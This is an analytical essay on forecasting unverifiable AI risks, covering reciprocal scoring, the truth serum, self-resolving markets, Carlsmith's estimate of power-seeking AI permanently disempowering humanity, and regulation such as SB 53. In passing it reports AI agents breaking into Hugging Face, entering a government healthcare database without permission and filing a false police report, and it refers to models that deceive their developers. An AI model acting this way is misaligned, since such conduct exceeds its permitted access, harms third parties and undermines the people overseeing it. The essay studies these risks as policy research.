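Some claims cannot be checked, however carefully people word them. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government rejected. Forecasters can still give probabilities for such claims, but nobody can score those probabilities against an outcome. Forecasters therefore need another reason to think hard and answer honestly, and readers need another way to judge their answers.

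### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring, which FRI used in its 2022 tournament, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast comes to the other team's median (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*).

Suppose two teams of five estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

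| | Forecasts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% | 3% |
| Team B | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% | 2% |

The penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median, which is 2% here. The member of Team A who said 3% gets (0.03 − 0.02)² = 0.0001, and the one who said 20% gets 0.0324. Both learn their scores the same day.

*Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce good forecasts. If each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose. But they could also both choose a different answer. Suppose three people win a prize only if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize.

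As a remedy, Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest including at least one person who will certainly do the work, and making sure the others know it. The others can then match that person's answer only by doing the work too. This assumes that everyone who works hard on the question will reach the same answer, which is reasonable for next month's oil price but a poor assumption for AI catastrophe. The sceptical and concerned groups in FRI's 2023 project argued for eight weeks and still ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%.

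### How it can reward conformity

Suppose someone believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 3%. If they care only about the prize, they should write 3%. In the researchers' model, forecasters care about the truth as well, and the best report is

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π),

where α is how much the person cares about being right and π is the size of the prize for matching. If α and π are equal, this person reports 11.5%. If the prize counts for nine times as much as the truth, they report 4.7%. A larger prize makes people work harder, but it also pulls anyone with an unusual view towards the expected consensus. The model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters expect others to see, on average, what they see themselves. People who know they are in a minority don't expect that.

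Private information creates a similar difficulty. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team won't have read it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade many teammates to change the team's median, so the method favours evidence that is easy to explain.

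The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. People rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the real outcome, and both groups beat a third group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the real outcome did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

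This is good evidence that people will try to be accurate when they have to match a group they believe is accurate. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this situation differs from two equal groups predicting each other. The instructions also told participants that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win.

The second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under various policies, such as a national mask mandate. They were asked to imagine each policy starting immediately with everything else unchanged, in order to isolate the policy's effect. Ordinary conditional forecasts don't do this.

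The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but their median forecasts of deaths, which could be checked, were too low. They forecast about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said their answers had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. A 15% distortion is small compared with the error in the death forecasts, but the distortion could be much larger on a question where honest estimates differ by a factor of 100.

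In their paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call such measures a silver standard and say people should treat them warily. They suggest pairing every long-range question with a prediction of the other team's answer, so that forecasters get feedback within days. The feedback would teach forecasters about each other's opinions, but it is unknown whether it would also teach them about the year 2100.

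### Truth serum and markets that settle themselves

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, is a scoring method meant to reward minority views. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers score well if they are more common than people predicted. Suppose a panel is asked whether an AI takeover this century is more likely than not. On average, its members predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Each yes scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and each no scores log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A separate score rewards good predictions of the split.

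Honest answers should score well because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who privately believes yes will expect yes to be more popular than the panel predicts, and therefore to score well. The theory applies only to a large panel whose members started with the same beliefs before learning different things.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. Most experiments on the truth serum never explained the scoring and just told people that honesty would earn them more. That promise seems to make people more honest. In one study, people with nothing at stake said they would donate 77% of their earnings, people who had heard the promise said 47%, and people who had to donate gave 44%. But the promise would probably work just as well without the truth serum. In a test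 of a related method that paid people for matching answers, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a market instead. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and everyone else according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one. Someone who raises the forecast from 5% to 10% gains if the market closes at 12% and loses if it closes at 4%.

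The last forecaster has seen the most information, so their forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. A trader can't mislead the last forecaster much if enough others bring new information in between. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything.

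The proof requires each person's information to be independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. Forecasts about AI catastrophe don't fit this well, because most forecasters have read the same few books and essays. A hundred traders who share one mistaken assumption could agree closely, and scoring them against the final forecast would reward them for it. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, which matter more here than another proof.

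All of these methods aim to get honest and careful opinions out of people. None can tell whether a whole group is wrong.

### A vote share mistaken for a probability

Even when a method works as intended, its results are easy to misreport. For example, the LEAP panel predicted a 23% vote share for "rapid" AI progress, and FRI first presented that figure as a probability.

FRI had also failed to mention that panellists would be choosing the scenario closest to reality, even if it was not an exact match. The rapid scenario includes AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days. A panellist could pick it as the closest of the three even if half of those things had not happened.

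What experts believe can also differ from what they expect colleagues to say. An expert who was sure of rapid progress, but thought most of the panel would be slow to admit it, could honestly have answered 10%. To prevent this confusion, the survey could have asked experts separately for their own probability of rapid progress and for the chance that more than half the panel would choose "rapid".

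Results from reciprocal scoring need the same care. "Forecasters put the risk at 3%" is a different finding from "forecasters expected other forecasters to put the risk at 3%", but headline writers will nearly always use the first.

### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to break an uncheckable claim into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand what power would let them do.

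| Step, by 2070 | Chance if the earlier steps hold | Running total | What people can check now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | What AI agents can do, and at what cost |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | What companies build and buy |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | In part, whether safety fixes hold in unfamiliar conditions |
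| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Incidents and their costs |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Very little |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Nothing, since this is a judgment about value |

The first two steps are the easiest to check, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 are strong evidence that AI can plan and coordinate. But becoming certain of both, while keeping Carlsmith's other figures, would only raise the total from 5.1% to 9.9%. The third step matters more to the dispute. A sceptic who gives it 10% instead of 40% gets a total of 1.3%, and someone who gives it 80% gets 10.3%.

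*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own list of claims, some of which are narrower. One of the narrower claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim directly, but not the claim that "humanity permanently loses power".

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can understate a risk. People rarely give any step more than about 90%, and ten steps at 90% come to 35%, so adding steps usually lowers the answer. People also find it hard to estimate a later step as if the earlier ones had really happened. Suppose three steps each have a 50% chance, but all depend on whether powerful AI is hard to control, which is as likely as not. Each step has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Multiplying 50% by itself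 three times gives 12.5%, but the correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%.

Carlsmith knew of both problems. He rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he acknowledges, this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. A shorter argument can also hide how many things have to go wrong.

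A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a less capable system might seize power. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. He excludes people who use AI to take power for themselves and catastrophes in which AI doesn't seek power, so the 5% is not an estimate of all existential risk from AI, although people often quote it as one.

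The total varies widely with the guesses behind it. Carlsmith found that low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and that his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the story was too specific, and that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%, although none of the six steps had been settled. The chain of steps is much more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding whether the total is 5% or 10%.

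### Should such numbers inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because none of the usual grounds for trusting a probability exist in this case.

Insurers can estimate the chance that a driver will crash because they have records of many similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction, and the possible comparisons, such as earlier technologies or species that humans wiped out, lead to different estimates. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without having seen many because they have a well-tested theory of how asteroids move, but nobody has a tested theory of what a superintelligent AI would do.

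That leaves personal judgment, which people could reasonably trust if the forecasters had shown skill at this kind of question. Brier scores can't show this well because they barely separate forecasts of 1% from forecasts of 0.1%, so a forecaster could exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still have an excellent record. FRI's tournament results support Narayanan and Kapoor, since forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risk.

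The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and that every decision assumes something about the probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk, and that a government values preventing the catastrophe at $100 trillion, about a year of world output. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above

$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%.

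A government that rejects the rule on these grounds is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official writes the number down. Karger and colleagues make the same point about the proposal to give up on forecasting and strengthen institutions instead. Strengthening institutions also costs money, so somebody has to decide which dangers to address first, and without explicit estimates they will rely on implicit ones.

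This reply correctly shows that officials can't avoid making a judgment, but it doesn't show that a survey's median is better than the judgment they would have made without it. A precise figure may also persuade them more than it should. The calculation also depends on the value placed on survival. If that value is large enough, almost any invented probability will justify almost any sacrifice.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise preferring policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risks, including very low ones. The same arithmetic can help find them. The $10 billion rule is worthwhile at the concerned group's 20% and, narrowly, at the sceptics' 0.12%, so a government needn't decide who is right. A halt to AI development that cost $5 trillion and removed half the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 10%. The two groups would disagree about that, and because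 no available method can establish which is right, the government would have to judge their arguments.

One suggestion from 2026 is to look for forms of subjective probability that institutions already accept, instead of arguing about whether subjective probabilities are respectable. Investors can't work out the chance that a company will go bankrupt next month from how often it has done so before, but they don't dismiss the possibility as speculation. Their guesses go into the share price, which other people then act on. Doctors also have to judge how far a patient differs from the average case.

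The comparison is a good answer to anyone who rejects every probability that isn't a frequency. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because thousands of other companies have gone bankrupt and investors who misjudge the danger lose money, while extinction markets have neither check. Credit ratings may be a better model than share prices, since agencies publish their reasons and revise ratings as the evidence changes. A standing panel could do the same for AI, publishing the full range of its members' estimates and what would change them. Regulators could then write rules that take effect when, for example, even the least worried quarter of the panel puts the risk above 1%. They would still need to protect the panel from pressure, because members who knew their numbers would trigger a costly rule would have a reason to adjust them.

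## Whether demanding checkable claims favours near-term, measurable harms

A government that acts only on dangers with published forecasts will neglect the dangers that nobody knows how to forecast. Some people fear that demanding checkable claims leads the whole debate about AI to neglect them too. Forecasting questions would cause this only if three things are true: people tend to write questions about what they can measure, the dangers covered by those questions get more attention, and policy favours the dangers that get more attention.

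The charge also tends to treat "near-term" and "measurable" as the same thing, which they aren't.

| | Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Already happening | Fraud losses that victims report | Subtle prejudice in how chatbots describe people |
| Still to come | An epidemic that kills 100,000 people | A slow loss of human influence |

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of prejudice. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make harmful statements about a group of people, but the model will still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is much harder to detect. A bias towards measurable harms would therefore also disadvantage people who worry about some of the harms AI does today.

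### What people write questions about

Most of the money in prediction markets is bet on subjects other than AI. Sports, cryptocurrency and elections dominate betting on Polymarket, and Asterisk found that sports account for roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi. In *Mantic Monday*, a column from January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander put sports at 81% on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket. He thinks regulation explains much of the difference, because American regulators tolerate sports betting but dislike markets on subjects such as war, and Polymarket had mostly operated offshore.

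A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk, removed categories such as sports and celebrities and used AI tools to sort the remaining 13,500 markets. About half (6,797) could in principle have been useful to somebody. A few dozen of those were about AI, with $25 million in total trading. Markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, economic indicators, policy and leaders' promises had about $6.6 billion in trading, more than 250 times as much.

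This neglect can't be due only to AI dangers being hard to measure. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which were easy to count and mattered a great deal at the time. The markets attracted an average of $8,000 each. Traders seem to prefer questions that are entertaining and settle quickly, and a measurable question may be neither entertaining nor quick to settle.

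Alexander listed the questions that he thought important disagreements depend on, including whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. He pointed out that some were far off, some depended on other events and some were hard to resolve, and that the exchanges had little reason to solve these problems while sports made them so much money.

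Trading volume is a poor guide to Metaculus and Manifold, where people mostly forecast without real money and have written plenty of questions about extinction. Nobody seems to have published a count of either site's AI questions by type of worry. Two people could make one by independently sorting every AI question open on a certain date, with a separate category for questions that only measure what AI can do. They would also need to compare each worry's share of the questions with its share of informed people's concern. For example, 2% of questions on gradual disempowerment would be too few only if informed people gave it much more than 2% of their concern.

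Research that set out to study catastrophe provides better evidence of a lean towards measurable harms. FRI dropped "unrecoverable dystopia" from its definition of catastrophe because it lacked satisfactory criteria for it. Its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, wrote in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that FRI's work on AI companies' safety policies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, the two worries that are easiest to turn into questions. The companies may have had other reasons to ask about these risks, since their policies already covered both. But whatever the reason, the first claim looks right for this kind of research.

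### Whether attention follows the questions

The best experiments on distraction concern a related claim, that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

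The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the 0.12 increase could be due to chance.

The second study found the strongest sign of distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many hypotheses tested, that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third study was larger and found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

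This is good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individuals, at least from reading a few headlines once. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether distant fears crowd out immediate harms, while the charge here is that countable harms crowd out distant fears. Their result suggests that people can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. That may well hold in both directions, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. The group that read only about immediate risks would come closer to a test. The data are public, so anyone could check whether that group became less concerned about existential risk. Even that check would be indirect, because the group read news stories rather than forecasts.

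A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make already documented harms less visible. This is nearly the reverse of the charge that demanding checkable claims favours near-term, measurable harms.

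On the big exchanges, topics seem to attract public attention before they attract questions. Asterisk's writer found that a story must already be large before enough people will trade on it, and had not seen news outlets report a story that a market had brought to light. Outlets do quote markets on wars they are already covering, but they often leave them out. Alexander noticed that articles about the January 2026 protests in Iran didn't mention a $6 million market on whether the country's supreme leader would fall, which readers would want to know.

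Even if attention and forecasting questions rose together, that wouldn't show which caused which. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this objection to the claim that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry. Similarly, an event like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can prompt both new forecasting questions and new hearings without the questions influencing the hearings.

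Claims that nobody can check have also drawn a great deal of attention. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no probability or date. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the question of existential risk soon reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and by November Britain was hosting a summit on AI safety. Officials took up the risk even though it had no resolution criteria. *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

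### Waiting for evidence

The summit led governments to commission a regular scientific review. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review itself dated quickly, since it covers research published before December 2025 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about seven months later.

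The 2026 edition of this review dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered, and kept to risks that arise from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the broader harms. The change is limited evidence against the charge that officials care only about well-documented harms. Several of the remaining chapters are about fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, where people can count the damage, and the review makes no policy recommendations, so it is only indirect evidence of what officials care about.

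Casper and colleagues describe a clearer case. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. The demand for evidence counted against a law about a danger that had not yet appeared. California still adopted SB 53, a milder law about much the same danger, the following year.

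Claims about present harms can fail the same test. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who dismissed action on discrimination by AI because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. A high standard of proof hurts whoever has the weaker evidence, who isn't always someone worried about the distant future.

Casper and colleagues compare demands for checkable claims to the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965, a doctor testifying to Congress on tobacco warned against acting and then having to retract. Casper and colleagues set this testimony beside recent statements on AI, and the two are hard to tell apart. They also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't list. Those unlisted ties are a good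 reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can use calls for more research to gain time. It is less useful for judging whether the evidence on AI takeover is strong enough to act on. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing evidence that existed, while nobody has comparable evidence about takeover. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, so their list has the same flaw as Andreessen's archive of failed warnings.

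The ozone layer is a better parallel, and it supports checkable claims because a prediction specific enough to check gave researchers a reason to make measurements. Casper and colleagues quote the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it.

Another of their examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth in 1986. Even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time. Engineers who treated those flights as strong evidence of safety made the same mistake as people who are reassured by a few years without an AI catastrophe.

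Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. For them, weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label, because the label produces information. They list 15 such measures for AI, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting whistleblowers. When they wrote in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI, and the institute's future was in doubt.

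Requiring developers to report incidents is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma, and it would also give forecasters more data. But it wouldn't remove the bias towards near-term, measurable harms, because someone still has to decide which incidents must be reported, and it is easier to write rules for those that cause deaths or financial losses.

### What a threshold leaves out

This happened with SB 53. According to an analysis on the California Legislature's website, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident during the bill's passage to those that "actually result in harm". Under the version the Assembly analysed, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights and waited a year to use them, the theft would not count during that year.

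The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires the deaths, injuries or damage to arise from "a single incident" to meet its threshold for catastrophe. Sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents would not qualify, and neither would a slow decline in human influence.

No one has reported any injuries or deaths from the attack on Hugging Face. It therefore falls outside the category for loss of control, although a separate category on models that deceive their developers might cover it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several advocacy groups filed against five AI companies, alleges similar cases, including that one AI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the allegations are true,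 forecasters would want to know about these early events, but requiring a death toll would exclude all of them.

These gaps didn't stop people from acting, and the debate changed within weeks of an attack in which nobody died. The advocacy groups sued under a general law on unfair business practices, which has no such threshold. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general also sued OpenAI and called the attack one of "80 known incidents". In August, Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed.

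There are still good reasons for a threshold. A law that made companies report every odd act by an AI agent would make the important cases hard to find, and a long list can be uninformative, as when a monitor classes export controls as an AI hazard. Aviation regulators collect near misses separately from crashes. SB 53 could do the same by keeping its threshold for catastrophes and adding a lower one for agents that get out of their intended environment, whether or not they hurt anyone.

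SB 53 favours sudden harms with a countable toll, and it excludes small present harms as well as slow future ones. It doesn't favour near-term harms, since it is a law about disasters that have not happened yet.

### The dispute over funding forecasts

The charge assumes that forecasts influence decisions. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a former top-ranked trader on Manifold argues that they hardly do. The trader estimates that donors connected with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on FRI, and sees no tangible results. Other charities can point to hens that no longer live in cages or to lives saved from malaria. The trader thinks forecasting survives because it is fun and lets people feel productive while making small changes to a market's probability.

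If that is right, a bias in the questions does little harm, because nobody with power reads the answers. The Asterisk writer reached a similar view of Metaculus, which has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions.

Rosenberg replied that FRI's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and American national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In one public example, the forecasts in FRI's 2022 tournament implied that AI would soon master most existing tests, and that progress on those tests had little bearing on disagreements about AI's impact. FRI was told that this helped persuade Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund better tests. Here forecasters showed a funder that some popular and easily measured results had little value, which is the opposite of what we would expect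 if the charge were right.

A single example that rests partly on FRI's word in its own defence is thin support for a claim of influence, as one commenter pointed out. The commenter added that Rosenberg had assumed any influence was good. A second commenter, who considered superforecasters' probability of extinction absurdly low, thought FRI might have made companies' policies worse. That objection assumes the right probability is already known, but it identifies a danger, because if a low estimate of extinction is wrong, nobody will find out in time. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had been mainly on biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts largely agree. This makes a serious error less likely, but it also confirms that the work has concentrated on the risks that are easiest to measure.

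The trader's standard favours benefits that are easy to count, which is the same bias that worries critics of checkable claims. Hens and malaria deaths are easier to count than the effects of research that slightly improves many decisions, so Rosenberg had to argue that FRI's benefits are real but diffuse. People who fear gradual disempowerment likewise have to argue to forecasters that the harm is real but diffuse.

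Rosenberg also concedes that prediction markets reward long-range and low-probability forecasts poorly and discourage traders from explaining their reasons. FRI pays experts directly to avoid this. In a discussion of the same post on another forum, a forecaster who runs a yearly survey of AI predictions would rather see effort go into work like AI 2027, whose value lies mainly in new ways of thinking about the problem rather than in its numbers. The survey is meant only to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and who predicts it well.

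Even a scenario benefits from containing claims that people can check. In AI 2027, robots fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. The trader and the forecaster had been arguing about whether the whole genre was useful, and this claim gave them something specific to disagree about. The trader offered to bet that robots would cover less than 20% of the ocean by the end of 2032. The forecaster, who was far more sympathetic to the scenario, thought there was about a one in three chance that they would cover at least that much by then.

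Checkable claims have shown people on both sides to be wrong. Superforecasters underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and virologists greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. A general statement that AI is or isn't dangerous would not have revealed either error. Some near-term questions also test a mechanism behind a distant fear. For example, researchers can measure this year how many planted mistakes officials catch in an AI's recommendations, which bears on whether people could keep control of their institutions later.

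### A lopsided discussion or a mistaken belief

People can talk mostly about one danger and still have accurate beliefs about another. Suppose AI poses a 5% risk of catastrophe through attacks, which forecasters can track, and a separate 5% risk through a slow loss of human influence, which they can't. New precautions then cut the first risk to 3%. Anyone following the forecasts will see a 40% fall, but the total risk has fallen by only 20%, from about 10% to 8%. An official who knows this can spend every meeting on attacks without holding a false belief, even though the agenda is lopsided, but would be wrong to announce that the danger from AI has fallen by 40%.

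Someone could show that the discussion is lopsided by comparing each worry's share of questions, hearings and research money with how much it concerns informed people. A mismatch wouldn't always be a fault, because it makes sense to give more attention and money to questions that somebody can answer.

Showing that people have come to believe something false takes an experiment. Researchers could give forecasts about fraud, ransomware and epidemics to one group of officials and none to another. Both groups would then estimate the chance of a slow loss of human influence and divide a fixed budget among all the dangers. The forecasts contain almost no information about the loss of influence, so they shouldn't change the estimates much. If the first group gave lower estimates than the second, the forecasts would have misled it. If the estimates matched but the first group gave less money to preventing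 the loss of influence, the forecasts would have changed its priorities but not its beliefs about the risk.
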